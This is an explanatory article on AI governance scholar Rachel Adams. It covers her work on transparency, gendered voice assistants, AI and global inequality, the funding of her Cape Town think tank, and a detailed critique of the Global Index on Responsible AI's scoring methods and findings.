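# Rachel Adams on AI, global inequality and responsible AI in Africa

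## Who is Rachel Adams, and what did she work on before global inequality?

Rachel Adams is a scholar of law and artificial intelligence. She founded the Global Center on AI Governance, a think tank in Cape Town. Since January 2026 she has also been Executive Director of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a research institute at the University of Cambridge. Her best-known works are *The New Empire of AI* (2024), a book on AI and global inequality, and the Global Index on Responsible AI, which compares how countries govern the technology. Before those, she wrote about the politics of transparency and about the female names and voices that companies give their digital assistants.

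Adams often uses the term "Global South", which loosely refers to the world's poorer countries, most of them former colonies. "Global North" refers to the richer ones. The terms follow geography only roughly, since Australia counts as North. The Center often calls the South the "Global Majority" because most people live there. The Index defines "responsible AI" as designing, developing, deploying and governing AI in ways that respect human rights and the principles of AI ethics. A face-recognition system that identified people almost perfectly would still fail to meet this definition if the police used it to track peaceful protesters.

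### From human rights law to AI policy

Adams came to AI from outside computing. The Connected Life Summit's speaker biography, *Dr. Rachel Adams*, lists degrees in English literature, international human rights law and philosophy, and all three subjects show in her writing. She tends to examine the stories people tell about a technology and then ask what the law could do.

Adams has worked for the South African Human Rights Commission, the public body that monitors rights in the country. By 2018 she was an early-career researcher at the Information Law and Policy Centre in London. When Routledge published her first book, *Transparency* (2020), she held a postdoctoral post at the centre and a senior research job at the Human Sciences Research Council, a large South African policy institute. *coded misogyny* (Blythe, 2020) introduces a conversation between Adams and Susan Leavy, a researcher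 at University College Dublin. Adams said she had just become chair of South Africa's expert group on AI, with the task of developing a national strategy, and found the prospect exciting and "really terrifying". She also recalled a recent conference where people wanted "agile laws" that a government could change overnight. She had replied that law-making is deliberately slow so that as many people as possible can take part.

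She then moved to Research ICT Africa, a think tank working on digital equality. According to APRI's short biography, *Rachel Adams*, she directed the think tank's Just AI Centre, led the African Observatory on Responsible AI and was principal investigator of the Index. An older profile from the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence adds that Canadian public money was already supporting the Observatory and the Index. The Center therefore took over two running projects and a funder.

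Sources differ on when the Global Center on AI Governance started. The Connected Life biography gives 2023. In the Center's *Annual Report 2024* (2025), Adams and her co-founder, Fola Adeleke, write that they set out to build it in early 2024, and the Center publicly announced its launch on 16 May that year in *Launch of a New Center on Equitable AI Governance* (2024). Planning or registration perhaps began in 2023, but the founders' own date is the better one to use.

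Adams took up her Cambridge appointment in January 2026, according to the Global Center on AI Governance's *Annual Report 2025/2026* (2026). The undated announcement from the university's Institute for Technology and Humanity, *Dr Rachel Adams*, says she starts "this week", alongside Stephen Cave as Academic Director. A United Nations biography from May 2025, ECOSOC's *Ms. Rachel Adams*, already listed her as a senior research fellow at the institute. She remains chief executive of the Center, where Adeleke is Executive Director.

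### What the Center does, and who pays

The Center had a team of 13 in its second year. Besides the Observatory and the Index, it teaches short courses with three South African universities, advises governments and acts as secretariat for a network of African and Asian policymakers. It also wrote a set of questions for a nationally representative survey of 3,095 South Africans, which found that about two-thirds understood very little about what the term "AI" means. This is a problem for anyone who wants the public to shape AI policy, and Adams treats the finding as a measure of how much work remains.

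Outside money pays for all this. The Center describes these grants and commissions, among others, in its two annual reports:

| Who paid | For what |
|---|---|
| Canada's International Development Research Centre and the UK Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office | The Observatory, the Index and, since 2025, a research hub on AI safety |
| Gates Foundation | Expert support for some 50 generative AI projects in poorer countries, and a report on the results |
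| Luminate | A report on technology and justice in Nigeria, Kenya and South Africa |
| Meta | A study of AI in Africa with three policy briefs, two of them on open-source AI; later, a report on aligning AI rules across Africa, the Middle East and Türkiye |
| Google | Model frameworks for testing and regulating AI, and a training toolkit for African data protection authorities |

The Center lists Google and Meta under "partners" and not under "funders", but both commissioned work from it, so the label does little to ease concerns about their influence. The Google project is the more sensitive because data protection authorities regulate companies such as Google, and Google commissioned training material for them. Meta was giving away its own language models when it commissioned the briefs on open-source AI, so it had a clear interest in African governments welcoming such models.

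None of this shows that either company altered a finding. But Adams complained at the launch that people and governments in the Global South lack the power to set the terms of the debate on AI, and commissioning research is one way to set them, because the client chooses the question. Adams has similar ties herself, as she sits on advisory bodies for the Gates Foundation and the British foreign office, both of which fund the Center.

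The Center's answer, so far as it has given one, is general. Adams calls the institution "rigorous, independent, globally connected", and the stated policy of its online magazine is to put intellectual independence ahead of promotional or paid content. Neither statement covers what happens when a company pays for a policy report and dislikes the conclusion. The accounts support a stronger defence, because they show that the flagship projects run on public money. The work on which most of Adams's reputation rests therefore depends on the aid budgets of two rich countries, one of them the former colonial power in South Africa, rather than on Silicon Valley. That is less of a conflict of interest than corporate money would be, but it is the kind of dependence that her later work is about. Such funding can also be fragile. The US aid agency USAID was a named backer at the launch but is absent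 from the funders in the 2025/2026 report.

### Transparency as a form of power

Adams's first book attacks the assumption behind most critics' demand that technology companies be more transparent. The project was at first more explicitly about race. The biographical note accompanying Ní Loideáin and Adams's *Gendered AI and the role of data protection law* (2018) gives the book's working title as "Transparency, Biopolitics and the Eschaton of Whiteness" and describes a study of how the global concept of transparency helps to mythologise whiteness.

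Adams's method in *Transparency* comes from the French philosopher Michel Foucault, who distrusted values so dominant that nobody questions them. His "archaeology" of an idea involves collecting what people have said about it and looking for the rules that made those statements possible, without presenting history as a steady progression towards the present. Adams gives "transparency leads to accountability" as an example of a statement to study this way. She treats it as discourse that needs explaining, whereas a campaigner would take it as a premise, or at least as a hypothesis to test.

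Adams starts with the usual history, which traces transparency to the Enlightenment. The French Declaration of the Rights of Man of 1789 protected the free communication of ideas. After the Second World War, the United Nations called freedom of information the "touchstone of all the freedoms" it stood for. But international human rights law expressly recognised a separate right of access to information only in 2006, when the Inter-American Court of Human Rights decided a case against Chile. Adams objects that the association with human rights "naturalised" transparency, making it look like a universal moral truth with no author and no politics. This obscures the fact that somebody still decides what to disclose and in what form.

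The metaphor helps to hide it. Glass is transparent because it adds nothing to what lies behind it, so calling a ministry transparent implies that its published documents show the ministry as it is, when in fact officials wrote and selected them. Adams also ties the metaphor to a Western habit of treating seeing as knowing, which leaves little room for other kinds of knowledge. She extends the critique in later chapters on fake news and AI, including a part titled "The Illusion of Transparency", and on people who learn to disclose themselves.

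The 1789 Declaration helps explain why disclosure might fail to produce accountability. Publishing information serves Article 11, which is about communicating ideas. But accountability also requires a person entitled to ask and an official who must answer, as in Article 15, which gives the community a right to demand an account from its agents.

The same gap appears with algorithms. Suppose a bank publishes the code of the system that scores loan applications. Few applicants can read the code, the bank withholds the data that shaped the scores, and the people it refused have gained no power to reverse the decision. Yet the bank can now advertise its openness. Large language models make the problem worse, because opening one up yields billions of numbers that specialists struggle to interpret. If Adams's argument is right, it makes sense to demand not only openness but also an inspector with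 the skill and legal power to examine the system, and a remedy for the people it harms.

Adams's argument is limited because showing that an idea has Western roots does not show that it is bad or that it serves Western interests. Her own country, South Africa, is a hard case for the argument. Its post-apartheid constitution includes a right of access to information, which covers information held by private bodies when someone needs it to protect a right. The drafters had lived under a secretive racial state and had their own reasons for wanting files opened. Adams has since come to rely on disclosure herself. The Index uses evidence that researchers collect country by country, and the Center planned to release all the evidence behind its second edition as open data.

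### Female machines, in stories and at home

In *Helen A'Loy and other tales of female automata*, Adams (2019) discussed the tradition of female robots in American fiction in order to respond to a well-known scheme by Cave, now her colleague at Cambridge, and Kanta Dihal. An essay in Strange Horizons describes this tradition as more than a century long and includes in it Lester del Rey's "Helen O'Loy", published in *Astounding Science Fiction* in December 1938. In that story, two friends modify a household robot, which then falls in love with one of them.

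Cave and Dihal (2019), in *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality*, surveyed 300 works and identified four hopes, each with a matching fear, with control mediating between the two. People hope AI will bring much longer lives but fear losing their identity in the process. They hope for a life without work but fear becoming redundant. They hope machines will satisfy their desires but fear that humans will then stop needing one another. They hope for power over others but fear that the machines will rebel.

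Adams told Leavy that this literature was "very flat from a gendered perspective". She argued that the hopes and fears are hard to separate when the machine is female. In Del Rey's story, for example, the quality that makes the robot a perfect wife also makes human women unnecessary. Adams also argues that giving real AI products a traditionally feminine character is an attempt to reconcile the hope with the fear. A machine that listens to everything in the house is alarming, but much less so if it sounds like an obliging secretary. She told Leavy that female design "tries to obscure" the surveillance and recording abilities of smart speakers.

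As literary interpretation, this shows that the pattern was available in the culture, but not that anyone at Apple or Amazon drew on it. The companies themselves cited customer preference and clear sounds that software recognises easily.

Adams and Nóra Ní Loideáin, an information-law scholar in London, examined Apple's Siri, Amazon's Alexa and Microsoft's Cortana. Some of their evidence is thin. They emphasize that Siri is a Nordic name for a beautiful woman who leads you to victory, but the meaning can hardly influence users who don't know it. The scripted replies are better evidence. When a user called Siri a "bitch", it answered "I'd blush if I could"; Alexa thanked the user for the feedback. The clearest example is in Adams's 2019 essay for The Conversation, *Artificial intelligence has a gender bias problem*. Samsung's assistant, Bixby, answered the same prompt differently in its female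 and male voices. Told "Let's talk dirty", the female voice replied that it did not want to end up on Santa's naughty list, while the male voice made a remark about soil erosion.

Adams and her co-author began their search for a legal remedy in Europe with the ban on discrimination in the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights. They classed the female persona as indirect discrimination because, although no one treats a particular woman worse, ordering a female voice about every day shapes how users see women and so puts women at a disadvantage later. They then turned to data protection law, which several scholars read as guarding other rights that data processing threatens, including equality. Under this reading, if a servile female persona carries a high risk for equality, the company would have to confront that risk before release in a data protection impact assessment, a study of risks that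 EU law requires before high-risk processing of personal data. This route is attractive because data protection law binds companies directly, while the Charter mainly binds EU institutions and governments.

In *Female Servitude by Default and Social Harm*, Ní Loideáin and Adams (2019) asked whether the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection regulator, could treat the gendering of virtual assistants as an unfair commercial practice. They also discussed the UN convention on discrimination against women and noted that human rights norms are hard to enforce against multinational companies.

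One weakness in the European argument is that an impact assessment examines the processing of personal data, and choosing a voice does not in itself process anyone's data. The claim of harm is also theoretical. It relies on the legal philosopher Mireille Hildebrandt's view that technologies reproduce our biases in new ways, without measuring whether people who use these assistants treat women differently. The authors themselves worried that regulators might lose sight of discrimination among all the other interests that data protection covers. They wanted impact assessments to be only one part of a wider policy.

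Much of their evidence is now out of date. Gendered Innovations, a Stanford project that summarises their legal argument, reports that Siri now answers the same insult with "I don't know how to respond to that", and that Alexa says it is not sure what outcome the user expects. Both replies still deflect the insult rather than telling the user to stop. Microsoft has discontinued Cortana. A Danish team has built a voice called Q, pitched between 145 and 175 hertz, which listeners find hard to identify as male or female. *Alexa, Google, Siri* documents that Amazon, Apple and Google all had guidelines by 2021 to avoid giving their assistants a gender.

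Default voices have changed less than guidelines. Live Science's *'The problem isn't just Siri or Alexa'* counts more than 8 billion voice assistants in 2024 and says they almost always default to female. This is somewhat too strong, because techUK's *Inclusive Conversational AI* names Siri's British English setting as an exception, and Apple has asked new English-speaking users to pick a voice since 2021.

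The bigger change is that newer assistants run on language models, which compose replies from patterns in their training data and from whatever character the developer has trained into them. When Adams and Ní Loideáin compiled their examples, a person had written each retort, so somebody had chosen "I'd blush if I could". In her conversation with Adams, Leavy worried that assistants with "the persona of pliant females" would learn to talk from misogynistic posts on Reddit. (Her example, OpenAI's GPT-2, in fact learned from web pages that Reddit users had linked to.) The shift to language models makes it harder to attribute a sexist reply to any one designer. It may also strengthen the legal argument where it is weak, because training a model on people's writing usually does involve processing personal data.

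## How does Adams think AI deepens global inequality?

Adams argues that European empires left behind an unequal world, that the AI industry relies on this inequality for cheap materials and labour, and that the industry's profits will widen the gap further. She developed the basis for this argument in "Can Artificial Intelligence Be Decolonized?", a 2021 paper in *Interdisciplinary Science Reviews*. Later works on AI and colonialism cite the paper, including *AI and the Epistemologies of the South* (2024). Her book *The New Empire of AI* presented the argument to general readers in November 2024.

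### Coloniality and AI ethics

Coloniality is the ranking of peoples and kinds of knowledge that colonial rule created and that outlasted it. In South Africa, two decades after apartheid ended in 1994, students were protesting that their universities still favoured Western ways of knowing and held back non-white students. Adams uses "decolonise" to mean undoing this ranking, which a country may still not have done long after independence.

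In the 2021 paper, Adams argues that AI ethics can work as a "colonial rationality". Colonial governments justified their rule as a moral mission to bring civilisation, and they reserved the right to decide what counted as moral. Companies and institutes in rich countries can repeat this pattern if they present their own ethical principles as universal. The people who build AI then decide which objections count, and the discussion no longer includes whether to build it at all.

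Adams also argues that AI sorts people by race. She calls this sorting "dividing practices", Foucault's term for the ways institutions separate the mad from the sane or the criminal from the law-abiding. One of her examples is the Gender Shades project, in which Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial software that guesses a person's gender from a photograph. IBM's product got about a third of darker-skinned women wrong, but fewer than one in a hundred lighter-skinned men. Training the software on more photographs of black women could even out the error rates, but it wouldn't meet Adams's objection, which is to the sorting itself. South African governments used biometric records to monitor the movements of black people under colonialism and apartheid, and more accurate software would have helped them do this.

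Adams tries to show why the question in her title needs asking, but she does not settle it. She places the question outside both current AI practice and the usual criticism of that practice. This position is in tension with her service on UNESCO's expert committee for implementing its recommendation on AI ethics. The two are compatible if AI ethics can be fixed by changing who writes it, and she seems to assume that it can in most of her later work.

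Mohamed, Png and Isaac had already taken a more practical approach to what they call "algorithmic coloniality" in *Decolonial AI* (2020). They offered developers three tactics, which *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* summarises: questioning the assumptions behind technical work, exchanging knowledge with the people it affects, and forming new communities that can contest harm. Developers could start on these immediately, but Adams's question doesn't give them a comparable starting point.

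### Who supplies AI and who owns it

Adams argues in the first chapter of *The New Empire of AI* (2024) that a conference in Switzerland set the agenda for South Africa, a country with other priorities. She begins at Davos in January 2016, where Klaus Schwab, the founder of the World Economic Forum, announced a "Fourth Industrial Revolution" with AI at its centre. Cyril Ramaphosa, then South Africa's deputy president, attended. After becoming president in 2018, he called for a commission of experts to plan the country's response. Adams recalls a meeting of South African social scientists around this time at which AI seemed remote from their immediate concerns of food, housing and violence against women.

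She adds that South Africa's Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality, has risen since the commission began, so the revolution has "thus far, failed in its promise". This is weak evidence, because a commission writes recommendations and few South African firms were using AI on a scale that could shift the national distribution of income. The pandemic and years of power cuts were far larger shocks.

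Her argument about the supply chain is stronger. A reader review of *The New Empire of AI* on Goodreads lists her main cases, starting with cobalt from Congo and lithium from Chile. *Constraint to Capability* (Rosén, Adams and Abdella, 2025), a later paper written with a software company, describes how such mining uses up scarce water and contaminates what is left. It also reports that AI servers often last only two or three years, and that exporters send much of the resulting electronic waste to poorer countries, where informal workers, some of them children, breathe toxic fumes as they take it apart.

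AI's share of the blame for the mining is hard to establish. Rosén and her co-authors connect the minerals to AI through the smartphones on which people use it, but people would own smartphones without AI, and electric cars use more cobalt than phones do. It would be fairer to blame the electronics and battery industries as a whole.

The link is much more direct for data work, because AI companies need people to label examples and filter out harmful material. Adams describes moderators, often refugees or people in desperate poverty, who watch videos of torture and sexual violence for up to 12 hours a day. Pay for data work in the Global South can be as low as $2 an hour, according to Fast Company's *How AI may exacerbate economic inequality and why it matters for businesses* (2025). Full-time work at that rate brings in about $4,000 a year, roughly twice Kenya's economic output per person.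 Even if that counts as a decent local wage, it does little for someone with lasting trauma and no medical cover, and it is a small share of the product's value.

Most of the profits from AI go to whoever owns the chips, the data centres and the models. In *The Dangers of Imposing Global North Approaches to AI Governance*, LaForge (2024) put Nvidia's share of the market for AI chips at up to 95%. He also attributed 101 of the 109 most important machine learning models to the United States, Western Europe or China. Africa has about 18% of the world's people and less than 1% of its data centre capacity, while India has nearly 20% of the people and 3% of the capacity.

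Money for new companies is even more concentrated. Kraus reports in *AI risks making global inequality worse* that more than 80% of private AI investment in 2024 went to the G7 group of rich democracies, 6% to China and 0.05% to all of Africa. Of more than 2,000 AI companies that received their first funding that year, nine were African. Africa produces about 3% of the world's output, so its share of AI investment was around a sixtieth of its share of the world economy, a gap too large for general poverty to explain.

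### How the gap widens

Adams explained the economic mechanism most clearly in her 2024 *Foreign Policy* essay, *AI Is Bad News for the Global South*. AI raises productivity, but mainly in industries that rich countries already dominate. The consultancy McKinsey expected the largest gains in high technology, banking and retail and the smallest in agriculture, which employs more Africans than any other sector. Using AI also requires infrastructure that many people lack. Adams writes that only 25% of people in sub-Saharan Africa have reliable internet access, and that African women are 32% less likely than men to use mobile internet. Automation also threatens the value of cheap labour, one of the few advantages poor countries have had. Companies have no reason to keep an overseas call centre if software can do the same work for less.

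Her main statistic is a 2017 forecast by the consultancy PwC that AI would add $15.7 trillion to the world economy by 2030, with 84% of it going to China, North America and Europe. Latin America would get 3%, and Africa, Oceania and the poorer Asian markets would together get 8%.

China, North America and Europe already produce about 70% of the world's output, so most of their 84% share in PwC's forecast reflects the size of their economies. The forecast still implies that the gap will widen, but by much less than the 84% figure might suggest. PwC published it five years before ChatGPT, and Adams and her co-authors were still using it in 2025.

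Adams also sees language as a source of disadvantage. She writes that developers train generative AI mostly on English, which makes its answers for other users "oftentimes useless, inaccurate, and biased", and that local innovators must put in at least twice the effort to make it work. In her 2021 paper, she mentions the Kenyan novelist Ngũgĩ wa Thiong'o, who gave up English as a literary language to write in Gikuyu, and for this reason she values African researchers' work on software for African languages. Her criticism is now partly out of date, since leading models write competent Swahili, which has over 200 million speakers, but they remain much worse at languages with little text online.

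Adams also thinks that AI models carry values. EthicsLab's *The Global Empire of AI* (2025) recounts the book's launch in Cape Town, where the hosts described AI as a project that reduces human flourishing to productivity, efficiency and optimisation. Adams is an honorary research associate of the EthicsLab, so this is a friendly account. The Goodreads summary gives more concrete cases from the book, such as software that overrides local customs when deciding who gets a loan. It also describes biometric systems that companies develop and test in poorer countries, where authoritarian governments use them to track people.

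### The consequences she predicts, and her remedies

Adams expects the damage to reach rich countries too. According to the publisher's summary of *The New Empire of AI*, opportunities concentrate in wealthy nations and people migrate towards them, politics becomes more unstable and populist, and the industry's neglect of its environmental impact causes climate-related disasters. In the first chapter, Adams also describes how governments use AI at borders to deny people entry, so on her account AI both encourages migration and helps rich states block it.

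The migration prediction needs more support. Emigration often rises as a very poor country gets richer, because more people can afford the journey. If AI does leave the poorest countries behind, fewer of their people may emigrate. Adams has a stronger case with skilled workers. Rosén and colleagues note that people born in India received over 70% of US H-1B work visas in 2023, and that many of them are AI engineers. But Indians were already receiving most of these visas long before the AI boom, so AI may intensify this brain drain but did not create it.

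On climate, Adams and her co-authors put data centres' electricity use at 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, about 1.5% of the world total, and cite an International Energy Agency projection that it could more than double by 2030. That is fast growth from a small base, so it can't support the idea that AI has so far been a major cause of climate disasters. The claim of local harm is easier to defend, because cooling typically takes about two litres of water per kilowatt-hour, which matters a great deal to farmers who share a dry river basin with a data centre.

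Adams proposes halting the current unequal course of AI, changing the incentives behind it and spreading its production and use beyond wealthy countries. The table of contents of *The New Empire of AI* lists a final chapter on the limits of AI ethics, what governments should do and the need for "a different kind of leader". The show notes for her interview with the podcast Conflict Tipping mention international regulation, more training and resources for governments in poorer countries, and stronger oversight bodies.

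This leaves open who would pay, and why companies that profit from the current arrangement would agree to change it. Effoduh, Eze and Ufot (2024) offer more usable detail in *Legal Infrastructure for Inclusive Tech Development*. They propose placing data centres near renewable power, combining public and private finance, giving countries access to computing power in phases, and making planned use of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Adams moves in this direction in her 2025 paper, which recommends regional data centres that several countries share.

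### Do the measurements support her?

The evidence on ownership strongly supports her argument. The United States and China control about 90% of the world's computing power. In July 2026 an independent United Nations panel warned that AI could worsen global inequality because adoption and investment were growing unevenly (*Rapid spread of AI may worsen global inequality, UN warns*, Irish Examiner, 2026).

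But data centres and investment show who produces AI, and a country can gain from a technology it doesn't produce. Few African countries make mobile phones, yet phones changed banking across the continent. To show that AI is widening the gap in living standards, Adams would need to compare productivity or incomes in countries that adopt AI at different speeds, and a forecast from 2017 can't provide that comparison.

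The evidence on jobs is mixed. Adams warned in *Foreign Policy* that automation would hit people with less education hardest, affecting much of the population of lower- and middle-income countries. Yet Rosén, Adams and Abdella cite an International Monetary Fund estimate that AI puts about 30% of jobs at risk in advanced economies, compared with 20% to 24% in emerging markets and 18% in low-income countries. Rich countries face more risk because they have more office work. Adams also cites the World Bank's estimate that generative AI could fully automate up to 5% of jobs in Latin America and the Caribbean, which is serious but far less than "much of the population".

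A narrower version of her claim still holds. The exposed jobs in poor countries include call-centre and clerical work, which has been a route into the middle class, and governments with little money can do less for people who lose these jobs. Less exposed work may also benefit less from AI, as with a farm where AI can't replace workers or help them. Adams fears that AI will push millions into insecure gig work. *AI Has a Labor Problem*, an article on Inequality.org, also cites the gig economy in questioning the World Bank's optimism about AI, at least without strong regulation.

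### Would poorer countries do better with more AI?

John Brinsley-Pirie, who wrote the most detailed criticism of the book among its Goodreads reviews, complains that Adams offers no counterfactual. For example, she blames AI for the spread of gig work without showing how its effect differs from trends already under way. He adds that AI also narrows gaps, through teaching apps, software that detects tuberculosis in medical images, and the African mobile money service M-Pesa. M-Pesa is a poor example, since it began in 2007 as a way to send money by text message and succeeded well before anyone added AI to it. The tuberculosis software is a better example, because many poor regions lack doctors to do that work.

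He is right that the counterfactual is missing, even if some of his examples fail. To judge whether AI makes Kenya poorer, readers need some idea of how Kenya would have done without it.

Adams became considerably more hopeful about AI in Africa between her *Foreign Policy* essay and *Constraint to Capability*. In the essay she described a Tanzanian researcher's app for farmers and a Ghanaian project to detect unsafe food, but judged such cases "still limited in scale and impact". *Constraint to Capability* praises InkubaLM, a small language model that the Johannesburg company Lelapa AI trained on African languages, and UlizaLlama, a Kenyan project that adapts open-source models to answer questions about maternal and newborn health. In December 2024 Adams predicted that most of the world would fall "further and further behind". A year or so later she and her co-authors wrote that being late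 "does not mean being behind", because countries without old systems can build leaner ones.

Her co-author Josefin Rosén works for SAS, which sells analytics software and has an interest in presenting AI adoption positively. Still, the two positions are compatible if the essay describes what is happening now and the paper describes what governments could do about it. Kate Kallot, who runs the data company Amini, is more optimistic than either. Kallot (2025) argues that people in the Global South should stop worrying about catching up and use AI as an equaliser, and she expects the real AI revolution to happen in cities such as Accra and Nairobi.

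Open-weight models strengthen Kallot's case. A developer in Accra can download one, adapt it to a local language and keep using it even if the company that made it changes its terms. But the developer still needs computing power, and usually waits for a foreign company to release the next version. Rosén and colleagues warn of this kind of dependence when they discuss "leapfrogging", where a country skips a stage of technology, as African countries did by going straight to mobile phones. That brought benefits, but it left users with little say in the systems' design and governance.

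Adams's two main complaints are also in tension. If AI exploits poor countries, they might want less to do with it, but if their problem is lack of access, they need more. The economist Joan Robinson remarked in 1962 that the misery of being exploited by capitalists is nothing compared to the misery of not being exploited at all. Many people in poorer countries seem to want access. In surveys that Rosén and colleagues cite, 80% of Indonesians and 77% of Thais thought AI would do more good than harm, against about 40% of Americans and Canadians. Adams can reply that she objects to the terms on which people take part, and a Congolese miner can suffer from both problems at once. But the two complaints lead to different priorities, and a government that accepts Robinson's point will spend on electricity and internet access before it addresses who owns the models.

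### Is "empire" the right word?

AI companies don't invade countries to sell their products, and even writers who use the colonial comparison have been uneasy about this difference. In her 2022 series on AI colonialism for *MIT Technology Review*, the journalist Karen Hao concedes that accusing the AI industry of repeating colonial violence would diminish past traumas, in a passage quoted by the newsletter writer suhairk.

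Adams accepts that the new empire differs from the old ones. According to EthicsLab, she describes a form of power that needs no territory, works through data and computation, and reaches into people's everyday decisions and emotions. Old and new empires both involve extraction, dependence, the sorting of populations and an alliance between states and private companies. The alliance has a good historical parallel in the East India Company, which ruled much of India for a century before the British Crown took over. *Decolonial AI as Disenclosure* (2024) also defends the term "AI colonialism" on the grounds that it leads people to see separate harms as parts of one structural injustice with a history.

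The distribution of AI power doesn't match colonial history very closely. Taiwan and South Korea, which make many of the world's most advanced chips, were Japanese colonies until 1945. China, which foreign powers divided into spheres of influence in the nineteenth century, is now one of the two AI superpowers. Britain ruled the largest empire in history, yet it now plans data centres that will run foreign AI systems. Colonial history helps explain why Congo exports cobalt and doesn't make chips, but it can't explain the overall pattern.

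Ereli (2026), in *The Compute Hierarchy*, offers an alternative that fits these cases better. He treats AI inequality as a matter of structural power, meaning the capacity to produce AI rather than just access to it, and sorts countries into three tiers by their control of computing power. This identifies Britain and South Korea as "middle powers" with problems of their own, which a division into North and South would hide. It also points to different remedies, since a country can negotiate for chips but can't change its colonial past. Ereli's scheme has less room for the question Adams started from in 2021, whose knowledge counts, since a country with plenty of chips could still train its models on another society's view of the world.

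## What does the Global Index on Responsible AI measure, and what has it found?

The Global Index on Responsible AI is Adams's attempt to find out what governments outside the richest countries are doing about AI, which few people had looked into until recently. She needs this information to test her argument that AI governance takes shape far from most of the people it affects. A researcher in each country gathers evidence of laws, policies and programmes on AI and human rights, and the Center turns that evidence into a score out of 100. The first edition came out in June 2024 and the second in July 2026.

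### How the 2024 edition made a score

*Global Index on Responsible AI 2024* (Adams, Adeleke and colleagues, 2024) ranked 138 countries and jurisdictions, 41 of them in Africa. One researcher per country answered 1,862 questions about the two years to November 2023, with 98 questions on each of 19 "thematic areas", such as gender equality, public procurement and transparency. A separate team then reviewed the answers.

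The index grouped its evidence into three pillars. Government frameworks are national laws, regulations, policies, strategies or guidelines that address AI in a given area. Government actions are steps to develop or carry out a framework, or programmes that a government runs without one. The third pillar covers non-state actors, meaning universities, civil society groups and companies. One Kenyan example is a Strathmore University study of the default gender of AI assistants, a subject Adams had also worked on.

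The team averaged each country's marks across the 19 areas to get three pillar scores. It then adjusted each score with a coefficient based on World Bank and Freedom House data about the rule of law, regulatory quality, government effectiveness, corruption, freedom of expression and freedom of association. The team's reasoning is that a law protects fewer people where courts are weak, and that campaigners achieve less where the state can silence them.

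The 2024 report doesn't state how much each pillar counts, but the published scores reveal it. IDFI's *Global Index on Responsible AI and Georgia's Results*, by a Georgian transparency group that worked on the Index, gives Georgia 28.30 for frameworks, 7.93 for actions and 16.69 for non-state actors, with a total of 17.83. The following formula gives exactly that total:

Score = 0.4 × frameworks + 0.4 × actions + 0.2 × non-state actors

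The formula also fits other countries in the full table in the Spanish version, *Índice Global sobre IA Responsable* (Adams, Adeleke and colleagues, 2024). The Netherlands came first with 86.16. Japan and Slovenia had similar totals, 52.21 and 49.58, although Japan had few frameworks and many government actions and Slovenia had the reverse.

The coefficients are harder to recover, because the table shows pillar scores only after the adjustment and the report gives no formula for it. If the team simply multiplied each pillar score by its coefficient, two imaginary countries with identical evidence would come out like this:

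| | Country A, strong institutions | Country B, weak institutions |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence (frameworks, actions, non-state) | 60, 50, 40 | 60, 50, 40 |
| Coefficients | 0.9, 0.9, 0.95 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.6 |
| Adjusted pillar scores | 54, 45, 38 | 30, 25, 24 |
| Final score | 47.2 | 26.8 |

The researchers found the same things in both places, so both would have scored 52 without the adjustment. The adjustment puts A 20 points ahead of B.

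### A new method in 2026

The second edition covers 135 countries from 1 November 2023 to 30 September 2025. The Center had planned to publish every year and to release this edition in early 2025. It came out more than a year late, when its most recent data were nine months old.

*Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (Adeleke, Adams and colleagues, 2026) describes a new grid of 38 indicators. Its five dimensions are labour and skills, ethics and sustainability, the inclusion of groups that AI might harm or leave out, trust and safety, and the state's own use of AI. For each dimension, the team looks at three pillars: AI policy, the engagement of civil society organisations, and "enabling conditions" such as the rule of law or the price of a phone. The last indicator penalises governments that use AI systems posing an unacceptable risk, taking between 4% and 10% off the final score.

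The most useful change is that researchers now assess a framework separately from its implementation. The old "actions" pillar combined work on implementing a law with unrelated government programmes, so a good score didn't show that anyone was applying the law. In 2026, researchers recorded whether each framework was binding, and whether it had a responsible body, a plan, a budget and some form of monitoring.

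In *Open Call* (2025), a November 2025 notice seeking web developers, the Global Center on AI Governance promised "time-series comparisons" in the new edition. Comparing overall scores between editions would be a mistake, because much of the movement must come from the method. Nigeria rose from 7.21 to 45.93, while the Netherlands fell from 86.16 to 69.58 even though the EU had adopted a major new AI law that applies there in the meantime.

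Rankings also can't be safely compared between the 2024 and 2026 editions. Norway, which ranked first in 2026, wasn't in the 2024 ranking. South Africa led the continent in 2024 with a score of 27.61 but isn't among Africa's leaders in 2026. Half of its 2024 points came from non-state actors, and it scored only 3.26 for frameworks. The new civil society pillar leaves out the universities and companies that were counted in 2024, which may explain much of South Africa's fall.

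A more reasonable comparison is the number of countries with a framework on a topic that both editions cover. That number rose from 24 to 55 for gender, but only from 33 to 39 for the protection of workers. The share of countries with a national AI policy or strategy rose from 39% to 54%. These counts still need some care because the list of countries changed between editions. The Center reports 29 new countries with gender frameworks, which would bring the total to 53, not 55. The other two may be countries that were added in the second edition.

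### What the second edition found

The average score is about 35, and no country reached 75. In *Global Index on Responsible AI*, Adams, Adeleke and colleagues (2026) found evidence of implementation in 55% of cases with an active framework, and in 45% of such cases in the Global South. A case is one topic in one country, so a single national strategy that mentions gender, children and languages counts as three cases. The 55% is therefore not the share of countries implementing their policies.

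Of the 135 countries, 55 have a framework that addresses gender and AI, and 24 of those show some evidence of implementing it. That is 44% of the countries with a framework but only 18% of all countries. The first percentage is better for judging whether governments follow through on their frameworks, and the second for judging how common implemented frameworks are across the countries studied.

The Center's press release, Global Center on AI Governance's *Artificial intelligence (AI) is Advancing Faster Than Governments Can Protect People*, breaks the results down by topic:

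| Topic | Countries with a framework |
|---|---|
| Transparency and explainability | 58% |
| AI literacy | 53% |
| Reskilling and upskilling | 53% |
| Children's rights | 41% |
| Gender equality | 41% |
| Cultural and linguistic diversity | 35% |
| Labour protections | 29% |
| Environmental impact | 27% |
| Disclosure of the government's own AI systems | 18% |

Governments are more willing to train people for AI than to restrict what employers and officials may do with it. A literacy campaign is popular and relatively cheap, while a right to challenge an algorithmic manager provokes opposition. The first and last rows also show that fewer than one in five countries require the state to disclose the AI systems it runs, even though most have some policy in favour of transparent AI.

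Northern countries average 55 points on the Index and Southern countries 27. The gap in policy coverage widened between the first and second editions, from 5.7 topics to 6.4. Southern countries' frameworks covered an average of 2.5 of the Index's topics in the first edition and 4.7 in the second, while Northern countries' covered 8.2 and then 11.1. The South's coverage grew by a larger percentage, 88% against 35%, because it started from a lower base, but the North added more topics per country.

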